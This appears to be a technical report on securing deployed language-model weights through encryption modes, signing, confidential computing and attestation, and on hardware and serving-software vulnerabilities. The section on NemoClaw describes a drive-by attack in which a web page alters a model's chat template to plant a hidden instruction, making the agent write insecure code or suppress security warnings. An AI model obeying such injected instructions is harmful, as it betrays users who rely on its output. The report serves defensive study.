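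### Encryption that does not reveal tampering

Nearly all of these tools use AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time. A mode of operation specifies how to apply AES to longer data. The usual mode for disks is XTS, which Brož and Sedláček find in Cryptsetup (the Linux tool for dm-crypt and LUKS), Microsoft's BitLocker and Opal drives. It encrypts each 16-byte block P as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

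where E is AES with the secret key and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. T depends on a second key, the number of the disk sector and the block's position within it, so identical weights in different places produce different ciphertext.

XTS ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. In *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, which approved XTS on behalf of the US standards agency NIST, Dworkin (2010) explains that the mode's designers wanted to encrypt data without expanding it. This left no room for an authentication tag, a short value that reveals changes to the data. Any ciphertext, even if altered, therefore decrypts to something, and the disk reports no error.

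If an intruder in the storage system changes one bit of the encrypted model, the affected block decrypts to 16 random bytes. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, these replace eight of the model's parameters. The intruder cannot choose the new values but can still do plenty of damage, because about half of all random bfloat16 values are 1 or larger in magnitude, while ordinary weights are mostly much smaller. An intruder who saved an earlier copy of the same sector can also put it back, and it will decrypt correctly to the old contents. Brož and Sedláček note that attackers may get repeated access to encrypted disk images in the cloud, which the stolen-disk scenario leaves out.

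They also discuss a limit on how much data one XTS key should encrypt. By their formula, after 1 TiB there is roughly a 1 in 2^56 chance that two blocks coincide in a way that could let a strong attacker insert chosen data. After 256 TiB, the chance is roughly 1 in 2^40. The 140 GB model is far smaller than either amount, but the key may cover a much larger volume. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft revision with limits of this kind, open for comments until 16 October. Even with such limits, XTS would have no authentication tag.

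Unlike XTS, Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) produces a tag. It encrypts a series of counter values with AES, combines the results with the weights, and computes a tag of up to 128 bits from the ciphertext. When the server decrypts the weights, it recomputes the tag and must reject the data if the two tags differ. Without this check, GCM would be easier to manipulate than XTS, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weights.

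GCM can also detect tampering that disk checks cannot. When the server itself decrypts the model file, the page cache holds ciphertext. If an intruder uses a flaw such as Copy Fail to change the cached copy, the tag no longer matches and the server refuses to load the data. As with a hash check, the server has to copy the data into its own memory before checking the tag.

### GCM's size limit and safe segments

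Each GCM operation uses a nonce, a value that must never be reused with the same key. The nonce is usually 96 bits long, and GCM appends a 32-bit counter that numbers the 16-byte blocks. After about four billion blocks, the counter would repeat its earlier values. The GCM part of *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) therefore limits one operation to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes less than 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB.

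The 140 GB model needs at least three segments if it is packed into one file, because two hold only 137.4 GB. The example's thirty files are each well below the limit for one segment. Much smaller segments are still better, because the server can check a segment's tag only after processing the whole segment. With three segments, it would have to hold tens of gigabytes of unchecked weights or start using them before the check.

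Splitting the thirty files into 64 MiB segments produces about 2,100 segments. Each needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which add about 59 KB in total. But because separate tags make each segment valid by itself, an attacker might swap two segments, leave out the last one, or insert one from another version that used the same key.

GCM can prevent this by also authenticating additional data that it doesn't encrypt. For each segment, the release process should include the model's name and version, the file name, the segment's number and the total number of segments. When decrypting, the server supplies the values it expects, so a segment in the wrong place fails the check.

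Using the same nonce twice with one key is the most dangerous mistake. Dworkin calls unique nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". If two segments share a key and a nonce, an attacker who XORs their ciphertexts gets the XOR of the two plaintexts. If the attacker knows one plaintext, perhaps because it comes from a public model, they can calculate the other. They may also be able to forge authentication tags.

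A safe rule is to create a new data key for every run of the release process and number the segments consecutively across all files, using the numbers as nonces. The run must not resume with the old key after a crash, because it might encrypt changed weights with nonces it has already used. Parallel workers need separate ranges of numbers.

If a company cannot guarantee that nonces never repeat, the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant that is much less vulnerable when they do. It decrypts within 5 percent of GCM's speed and encrypts at about two-thirds of it. This is a good tradeoff for a model that the company encrypts once and decrypts at every start.

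NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) says the next version of GCM will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. It also proposes a wider variant for larger amounts of data. Companies can prepare for the tag change now by using full 128-bit tags.

### How long decryption takes

Zhu and colleagues profiled PyTorch loading one encrypted tensor of about 300 MiB. Loading took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055, so AES-GCM alone ran at about 5.6 GB per second. Nearly all the remaining time went to copying the encrypted data and converting the result into a Python object.

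Whole models loaded much more slowly with encryption. In vLLM, Qwen3-32B, which is about half the size of the example, took 111.9 seconds to load instead of 7.6. The paper gives an average slowdown of about 8 times for vLLM, but the loading times it lists for six models imply about 13 times.

Both figures probably exaggerate the slowdown on a newly started node. The test machine stored the models on a hard disk, which could not deliver over 60 GB in 7.6 seconds, so the unencrypted files must already have been in memory. Reading them from the disk would have taken several minutes with or without encryption.

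For comparison, NVIDIA measured how fast its own streaming tool loads an unencrypted 15 GB model from three kinds of Amazon storage. Scaled up to 140 GB, the measurements give these rough times:

| Step | Measured rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from a standard cloud disk | 1.0 GB/s | 134 seconds |
| Reading from a faster cloud disk | 2.0 GB/s | 70 seconds |
| Reading from Amazon's S3 object store | 3.1 GB/s | 46 seconds |
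| AES-GCM decryption alone | 5.6 GB/s | 25 seconds |
| Loading with *CryptoTensors* in vLLM | 0.6 GB/s | 4 minutes |

Decryption was faster than reading in all three cases, so a loader that decrypted one segment while reading the next should add little to the start-up time. The four minutes are mostly due to the loader being a prototype. Splitting the model across four GPUs could add more time. Each tag covers a whole segment or tensor, so if each GPU's process needs a quarter of every tensor, all four processes may have to decrypt the whole model.

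Once the model is loaded, encrypting the stored file barely affects generation speed. Qwen3-32B produced 42.9 tokens per second when loaded from the encrypted file and 43.1 when loaded from the unencrypted one.

Companies could save time by encrypting only part of the model. Encrypting a random 10 percent of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5 percent to the time it took to save. Zhu and colleagues suggest that partial encryption can still give strong confidentiality if the developer encrypts the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. This is plausible for a small addition to a public model, but they did not test whether a thief could repair or retrain a model with some tensors missing. The company in the example should encrypt all its weights because they are all secret.

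### Signing before or after encryption

Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe left open whether to sign a model before or after encrypting it. A signature on the plaintext covers the weights that the release team approved. It can be created as soon as training ends, and it stays valid when the company encrypts the model again with another key. However, only someone who can decrypt the model can check the signature. The server would have to request the data key and process 140 GB before discovering that an attacker had replaced the files.

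Any person or system with the public key, including the object store's scanner and the cluster's admission control, can check a signature on the ciphertext. The server can reject a substituted file before contacting the key service. However, the signature covers only one encrypted copy, so encrypting the weights with a new data key requires a new signature.

*CryptoTensors* signs the header after encryption. The header contains every tensor's nonce, tag and wrapped key, and the loader checks the signature before it decrypts anything. The loader finds the public key through an address in the same header, so the company must restrict the loader to keys the company already trusts.

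Signing the tags is also weaker than signing digests. Dworkin warns that the function behind GCM's tag is not a cryptographic hash function by itself. Someone who knows the data key can change most of a tensor and then adjust one 16-byte block so that the old tag still matches. An intruder with the data key from a server and write access to the model store could therefore replace the weights while the *CryptoTensors* signature stayed valid. Zhu and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model by assuming that the attacker lacks the keys, but every running server has had the data key at some point.

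The example avoids this weakness by listing SHA-256 digests of the encrypted files in `manifest.json` and signing the list. It is best to sign twice. The release team signs a list of the plaintext weights' digests when training ends, and the release process then checks that signature, encrypts the weights and signs the manifest. The manifest should include a digest of the plaintext list, which ties the encrypted copy to the approved weights. The plaintext list should stay private, because anyone with a leaked file could use it to confirm that the file was genuine.

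At start-up, the server checks the manifest's signature and the ciphertext digests, requests the key, and decrypts the same bytes it has just checked. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) compared loading times for using verified bytes and for opening the files again by path. The median was 6.2 seconds with verified bytes and 5.6 seconds with reopened files, but the paired comparison is compatible with verified bytes being anywhere from 10 percent faster to 30 percent slower. The company can compare the decrypted weights with the original list in occasional audits to avoid a second round of hashing at every start.

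### What official guidance asks for

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is less specific about encryption than RAND's 2024 security levels, and its deployment section names no algorithm or key service. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, covers outputs and logs as well as weights.

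| Guidance | Encryption | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 levels, from SL2 | 256-bit | In a key management system |
| Hodgson and colleagues | At rest and in transit; hardware-based at rest | No specific requirement |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | At rest; the latest version of TLS, the usual web encryption, in transit | In an HSM |

RAND says in its deployment section that encrypting weights at rest and in transit ensures both confidentiality and integrity. This is true of GCM, but often not of the hardware encryption RAND also recommends. Self-encrypting drives commonly use XTS, which does not authenticate data, so a company cannot rely on such drives to detect tampering.

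A company could also follow all this guidance without encrypting the model file itself. Self-encrypting drives on the nodes and an object store with its keys in an HSM would probably meet the guidance, but anyone with a leaked credential that has permission to use the key could still download 140 GB of plaintext. In the example deployment, encrypting the file and using a separate key service prevents this but makes the model start more slowly.

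Published accounts of how large developers encrypt their weights are less precise than the guidance. Zhu and colleagues describe a mix of private clouds, custom protocols, encrypted delivery and legal agreements. Encryption does not protect weights from an employee whose job includes decrypting them. Anthropic's published controls include two-person approval for access to weights, which addresses this threat.

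## Protecting weights in memory with confidential computing

Once the model server has decrypted the 140 GB of weights, anyone with root access to the host can copy them from memory, even if the server runs in an ordinary virtual machine. Confidential computing runs the server in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses hardware to protect the server's execution and should prevent the host's administrator from reading its memory. The company's key service then gives the data key only to a TEE that is running approved software.

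On a server, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it prevents the hypervisor from secretly remapping that memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

### From an encrypted file to a running server

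Confidential Containers, an open-source project, uses Kata to start each pod in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes such a deployment, in which Kubernetes still schedules and restarts the pods, but the weights are encrypted whenever they are outside the pods.

Before deployment, the company encrypts the weights, builds one image for the virtual machine and another for the model server, and records the hash of each image. When Kubernetes places the pod on a node, the host loads the virtual machine's firmware and kernel into protected memory, and the processor hashes them. If the host loaded a different kernel, the processor would record a different hash.

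An agent in the virtual machine next asks the key service for the data key. The service replies with a nonce, a random number generated for this request. The agent creates a temporary key pair and asks the processor for an attestation report, a signed statement that covers the hashes, the nonce and the temporary public key. The manufacturer's certificates show that the signature comes from a genuine processor. The GPU signs a second report about its firmware and mode.

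A verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with values that the company approved in advance. Without those values, a report from a modified kernel or an unexpected program would be just as valid, according to kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026). In Confidential Containers, a component called Trustee checks the reports and hands out the keys (Red Hat, 2026).

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the kinds of evidence that the verifier checks. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the company could set these conditions:

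| Evidence | Approved value | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Genuine AMD or Intel chip with patched firmware | A TEE imitated in software; known hardware flaws |
| Virtual machine | Hashes of the approved firmware and kernel; debug mode off | A modified kernel that copies the weights |
| Container | Digest of the approved server image; no interactive commands | A different program, or a command session in the pod |
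| GPU | Genuine NVIDIA chip with confidential mode on | Sending the weights to an unprotected GPU |
| Nonce | The number that the key service has just issued | Reuse of an old report |

If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key. Only the virtual machine has the private key, so the host can pass the message on but cannot read it. This exchange is a large improvement on a key service that only checks an access token, because an intruder who steals the token from the node cannot produce a matching report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the exchange in more detail.

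The server then decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU. The GPU cannot read this memory directly, so the driver encrypts each piece again with AES-GCM and places it in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the piece and decrypts it. Root on the host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.

Two recent papers disagree about whether weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe them as encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, cite an earlier study of the hardware and say that the GPU blocks outside access to this memory but does not encrypt it. The difference would matter mainly against an attacker who could tap the GPU's memory chips, rather than an administrator who attacks through software.

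A company can try the key service before buying special hardware. NVIDIA publishes an exercise in which a test program on an ordinary Linux machine requests a secret from Trustee. The expected result is a refusal, which shows that the request reached the verifier and that the policy works.

### Confidential serving in KServe

KServe has merged support for encrypted models. According to Kliukovkin, its storage initializer, which downloads the model, recognises files in the standard JSON Web Encryption (JWE) format and decrypts them inside the TEE. A JWE file stores encrypted data with an authentication tag and usually the wrapped key.

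In the example, if the storage initializer writes the decrypted weights to its usual temporary volume, that volume has to be in the virtual machine's protected memory or on a disk that the virtual machine encrypts itself. Otherwise the host could read the plaintext weights from the volume. Keeping all 140 GB in memory would exceed the pod's 128 GiB limit before the server started.

The feature works for models from object stores and model hubs, but not for models packaged as container images. It therefore can't use the cached images that made later starts much faster in Kliukovkin's test. The company also has to include the storage initializer in its list of approved software, because the initializer handles the key and the plaintext.

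Weights encrypted with JWE still need the release team's signature. If the company wraps its data keys with a public key, anyone who has that public key can encrypt altered weights, and the storage initializer will decrypt them without an error. Kliukovkin calls signature checking the missing counterpart to KServe's encryption.

### Where the key service should run

With attestation, the company no longer has to trust the host with the weights, but it depends heavily on the key service. Anyone who can edit the service's policy can remove the requirement for an attestation report and then decrypt the weights on any machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the service.

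The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option and may already support attestation. But an intruder who takes over the company's cloud administrator account can use it both to find the encrypted weights and to change the key policy. The provider, which controls the service, could also bypass the policy.

A key service on the company's own machines, outside that cloud, avoids both problems. But the company itself then has to protect the keys and the network connection, and it needs software that checks attestation reports correctly. A mistake in that software could let a malicious virtual machine pass the check.

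The service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. This setup is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key if the machine restarted.

If the company in the example rents its nodes, it seems best to run the key service on its own machines, because encrypting the weights does little to protect them from a provider that also controls the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a server needs to start. This would prevent unexpected key requests, but Kubernetes could not add or restart servers by itself during a surge in demand.

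### What attestation does not prove

An attestation report identifies the software that started but doesn't establish that it is safe. If the approved version of vLLM had a flaw that let a customer run code with a malformed request, that code would run inside the TEE and could read the weights there. A new report would still show the approved hashes, because the attack would change the program only in memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists flawed serving code among the threats that confidential containers do not protect against, along with malicious images from the model provider, applications that log customers' requests, and a compromised administrator of the key service.

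Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the software in the TEE as small as possible, for example by starting from an empty container image. A language model server still needs Python, PyTorch, the GPU driver and a Linux kernel, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

Rollback is a risk here too. If the company fixes a flaw in vLLM but leaves the old image's hash on the approved list, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The company should remove the old hash as soon as the last server has moved to the new version.

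Also, no one can tell from a hash how the company built the image. If an intruder in the build system adds code that leaks the weights, the company will unknowingly approve the hash of the altered image. Reproducible builds help detect such tampering because two teams can separately build the image from the same reviewed source code and check that the results are identical.

Attestation is also incomplete for some servers with several GPUs. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU B300 machines, a program on the host called Fabric Manager configures the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a virtual machine can check its GPUs and the state of their links, but not Fabric Manager or the routes it sets. The GPUs encrypt the traffic on these links, so a wrong route should not by itself reveal the weights. But the company still has to trust Fabric Manager, which a single-GPU server does not use.

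The host also still controls whether the server runs. Its administrator can delete the pod or disconnect the network at any time.

### Attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and British universities, needed a board that cost about $50. The board behaved normally while the machine started, then redirected some memory addresses on command. The attackers could then capture encrypted data and put it back later. This let them read plaintext on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, and make a modified virtual machine pass attestation on SEV-SNP. The board worked with DDR4 memory but not with the newer DDR5.

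WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitored the traffic between the processor and DDR4 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor encrypts memory much as XTS encrypts disks, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By matching ciphertexts with known values, the researchers recovered the secret key that an SGX machine used to sign its attestation reports.

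TEE.fail, largely by the same researchers, extended the method to DDR5, and so to TDX and current versions of SEV-SNP. The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its host operating system. The researchers extracted Intel attestation keys and used them to forge TDX reports. They also used the forged reports to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode, making an AI workload appear to have GPU protection when it had none.

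Forged reports are the most serious result for the company in the example, because the attacker does not need physical access to its machines. An attacker who could reach the key service could buy a server, extract its attestation key and send the service a forged report with the approved hashes. They would receive the data key on an unprotected computer and could decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights they had. The company can make this harder by accepting reports only from processors it has registered, because an attacker would then need physical access to one of those machines.

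AMD and Intel replied that such physical attacks are outside their threat models, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA also says that its confidential containers do not stop physical attacks. Asad and Grunseid are therefore too optimistic when they say the technology shuts out people with physical access. RAND's requirements for SL4, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, include a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Today's products do not meet that requirement by themselves, so a company aiming for SL4 also has to control who can open the machines.

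Weights in memory are hardest to protect when the machines belong to a customer. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) proposed KServe, vLLM and Confidential Containers for companies that install their models on customers' premises, where the customers' administrators have full access to the hardware. The design should stop an administrator who relies on ordinary software tools, but one who has an interposer and the skill to use it could still defeat the protection.

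Manufacturers do fix vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit with software alone. In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, an attack in which a malicious hypervisor corrupts the table that SEV-SNP uses to record which memory belongs to which virtual machine. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA published StackWarp, which lets a malicious host disturb the execution of a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD issued updates for both. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so the key service can refuse machines that have not installed the updates.

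### What confidential mode costs

The usual reference for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs is a 2024 benchmark by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, in which confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the team identified transfers between the CPU and GPU as an important source of the delay.

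Newer results for Blackwell GPUs vary much more. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, and Yin and Wang tested B300s. Both teams used TDX and compared the same models with confidential mode on and off. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| GPUs | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
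| 1 B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request per second | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, standard vLLM | 25% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B at four bits per parameter, modified SGLang | About 1%; 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
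| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture of experts, modified SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | The same | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | The same, but 256-token answers | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |

GPUs calculate almost as fast with confidential computing as without it. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU.

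Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay each time the CPU submits work to the GPU. With Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM made about 185 submissions for each step, in which the model produces one token for every request in progress. The expected delay per step is therefore

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

With eight simultaneous requests, the measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which is close to this estimate. A server can avoid most of the delay by recording the GPU's commands once and submitting them together as a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

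Yin and Wang found that copying mattered more than submissions. A model server normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones. In confidential mode, these copies run one at a time and the server waits for them. Turning off this overlap with the vLLM setting `--no-async-scheduling` raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode. The two teams used different GPUs, models and loads, so each may be right about its own server. Asad and Grunseid's modified SGLang also moves the copying to a separate thread.

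Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, both found that standard software can lose a quarter or more of its throughput, and that changing the software recovers most of that loss. An operator who installs an unmodified server will probably lose more than the 1 to 3 percent that tuned systems lose.

Encrypting the links between GPUs reduced bandwidth on the B200s by 10 to 18 percent, a separate loss that software cannot remove. The loss is greatest for long prompts with short answers, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. Using fewer GPUs reduces this traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs delivered 94 percent of its throughput on eight.

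None of these tests matches the example exactly. MiniMax-M2.7 uses only 6 billion parameters per token, so the balance between calculation and traffic would be different for a model that uses all 70 billion. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB model would fit on one GPU, leaving 43 GB for requests in progress and avoiding traffic between GPUs. On older Hopper machines, NVIDIA's multi-GPU design gives all the connected GPUs to one tenant, so a server that needs four of eight has to reserve all eight.

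Confidential computing can slow start-up more than serving. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, onto a B300 in confidential mode. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, and their own loader, which sends data through several channels prepared in advance, took 8.4 seconds. At the same rates, the example's 140 GB would take about ten and a half minutes or 19 seconds. Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold slowdown Yin and Wang report is the difference between the loaders, not the slowdown caused by the protection. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machine take.

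Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling, because precise timings could reveal protected data, and blocks direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, which makes it harder to split a model across machines. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let the virtual machine communicate with GPUs and network cards without the extra buffers, but Asad and Grunseid's server did not yet support it.

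### Users' data and the provider's weights

Companies also use the same hardware to keep customers' data from the model provider. Protecting weights and protecting customer data involve different adversaries, and a system can do one without the other.

| | Protecting the provider's weights | Protecting users' data |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be unable to read them | Whoever runs the host | Whoever runs the host, and the model provider |
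| Who checks the attestation report | The provider's key service | The user's own software, or a key service that the user trusts |
| What the approved software must not do | Send the weights out of the TEE | Log, keep or forward prompts and answers |

In the example, the gateway decrypts customers' requests before it passes them to the server. A TEE would stop the host from reading the weights, but the company could still read every prompt. To prevent this, the customer's software would have to check the server's report and encrypt each prompt so that only a key held in the TEE could decrypt it. Conversely, a hospital could use a TEE to protect patient records it sends to a public model, whose weights need no protection.

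Customers also need a reason to trust the approved software. A report with the right hash does not give them one if the company wrote the program and nobody else has read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the code in the TEE to be open to all parties, including customers if their data is to stay private from the provider. The code can be open because it contains no secrets, as the weights and prompts arrive later, encrypted.

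Customers cannot introduce this protection by themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and evaluated 50 defences. Every defence that used hardware or cryptography to protect customers from the provider needed the provider's cooperation. A company protecting its weights has more freedom because it can choose the hardware, encrypt the model and withhold the key from any machine that fails its checks.

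## Theft and tampering through the server's permitted access

The server for the 70-billion-parameter model has to read the weights and answer requests from people the company doesn't know. An attacker who acts through the server therefore doesn't have to break file-access rules or obtain the decryption key. Some attackers exploit a flaw in the serving software or a management function left open. Others pay for access and learn from the model's answers.

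### Flaws that outsiders can reach

Besides processing text, some model servers decode images and video, fetch files from web addresses or convert models between formats. Each task adds code that an outsider can target with malformed data.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes two errors in vLLM that together let an outsider run commands on the server. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot predict where to write. The first error was that vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message containing one of these addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduced the attacker's search from four billion guesses to about eight. The second error was in vLLM's video-decoding library, which could write past the end of its allotted memory.

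The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. vLLM requires no password by default, and GitLab warns that the attack was possible even on servers that required an API key. The attack worked against servers running video models, so a text-only model would not have been at risk.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, lists no suitable workaround and warns of full compromise of the affected system. In the example's pod, the attacker's commands would run as user 2000 with no capabilities, and taking over the node would also require a container escape. The `deny-all` network policy would stop the server from fetching a malicious video, but not from decoding one sent inside the request. An intruder could still read the weights and customers' prompts, but could send them out only through replies to the gateway, where the company can limit the rate.

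LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a simpler flaw. The server fetched whatever was at any image address included in a request, even if the address was on the operator's internal network. An outsider could therefore use it to reach machines closed to the internet. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy server that the security company had set up. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to get credentials from the cloud metadata service, looked for databases and tested a management function that disconnects linked servers.

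This flaw does not let anyone run code, but it could still lead to weight theft because, as Sysdig notes, GPU machines' credentials often carry broad rights to stored models. The example's network policy would block requests to the metadata service and other internal machines, but not connections within the pod, so a database in the server's pod would still be reachable. On Amazon's cloud, operators can also require the newer version of the metadata service, which uses a session token that an attacker cannot obtain through this kind of flaw.

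The attack came about three and a half days after LMDeploy's own page published the advisory on 18 April, and 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub's main advisory page listed the flaw, which is the interval Sysdig emphasises. Both intervals are too short for a company that installs updates once a month. No public exploit existed at the time, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory's description.

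An error in Ollama exposed the server's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama did not check the size stated in an uploaded model file. If the file contained less data than stated, Ollama read neighbouring memory and saved it as part of the new model. The leaked memory could include users' conversations, operators' instructions and access keys. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives 0.17.1 as the first version without the flaw.

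A container does not prevent this leak, because the memory belongs to the server. The attacker retrieved the data by having Ollama upload the new model to an outside server. Blocking outgoing connections would stop that upload, and a server without stored credentials has fewer secrets to leak. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet, far more than SentinelLABS and Censys found, so the number is uncertain.

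NVIDIA Triton had a flaw in its login check. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24207 (GCVE-0-2026-24207)* (2026) lists all versions before r26.03 as affected and states that an attacker who bypassed the check might be able to run code. The record showed no known exploitation when published in May. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) announced more vulnerabilities in versions before 26.05, so operators who had installed r26.03 had to update again. In the example, only the gateway can connect to the server, so an outsider would first have to pass the gateway's separate login check.

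### A changed chat template in NemoClaw

An open management interface can let an attacker change how a model behaves without running any code on the server. NemoClaw is an NVIDIA tool that runs OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a container-based sandbox. The agent can use a model running in Ollama on the same machine but outside the sandbox. In August 2026, researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious web page could take control of this Ollama server when the user visited the page.

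*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) traces the flaw to a network setting. Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own machine (Cyera gives a different default), so the sandboxed agent could not reach it. NemoClaw therefore made Ollama listen on every network interface, but reported to the user that it was running on "localhost", meaning the machine itself. Ollama requires no password. It uses two checks to reject commands from web pages, but it skips one when listening on all interfaces, and the researchers found a way past the other. Any device on the same local network could also connect directly.

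The researchers used this access to change the model's chat template, which arranges the application's instructions and the user's messages into the single text that the model reads. The altered template added a hidden instruction to the application's instructions. The template applies to every request, and programs that use the model cannot see it. Changing the default instructions stored with the model would not have worked, because the instructions OpenClaw sends with each request replace them.

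The change to the template lasted across conversations and affected every program that used the model. An attacker could use it to make the agent write insecure code or stop warning about security problems. The attack did not require changing the weights, so comparing their digests would not reveal it. An operator could detect it by checking the template against a signed file list, but only if they repeated the check after the server had started.

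NemoClaw's sandbox limited what the agent could do to the user's machine. It did not protect the model server, Ollama, which ran outside the sandbox, or the source code and cloud services that the agent had permission to use. Itach and Luz conclude that these permissions determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. Ollama should have required a password and accepted connections only from the sandbox. In the example, the gateway should forward requests for answers and reject all management commands, even from customers with valid accounts. The read-only mount also stops an intruder from saving a changed template with the model.

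According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, NVIDIA released a patch on 25 August and rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10. NVIDIA's description mentions information disclosure and denial of service but not tampering. The vulnerability record, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), lists the integrity impact as "none", which is hard to reconcile with the model-poisoning demonstration. An operator who relied on the record could underestimate the flaw. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* found no reports of real attacks when Oasis Security disclosed the flaw.

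### Many users in one server

All customers of the example's model share one server, which processes their requests in batches to use the GPUs efficiently. A container surrounds the whole server, so it cannot separate one customer's data from another's within the server. A separate server for each customer would solve this, but ten customers would then need 40 GPUs instead of four.

Much of the customers' data is in the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them. The server's own records determine which part of the cache belongs to which request. Mistakes in this kind of record-keeping can expose private data without any attack. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and OpenAI temporarily took the service offline.

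*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intruder can cause such a leak deliberately. The researchers exploited a known flaw in versions of vLLM before 0.8.0 and altered vLLM's records so that every request used the first request's cache. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, and both received a greeting addressed to Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, and Alice's data moved between requests entirely in GPU memory, which ordinary security tools do not monitor.

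GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking) takes control of the GPUs away from the model server, vLLM, and gives sole access to a small monitor program in a separate virtual machine. Each user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. vLLM still schedules requests but handles only encrypted tokens, which the monitor decrypts just before sending them to the GPUs.

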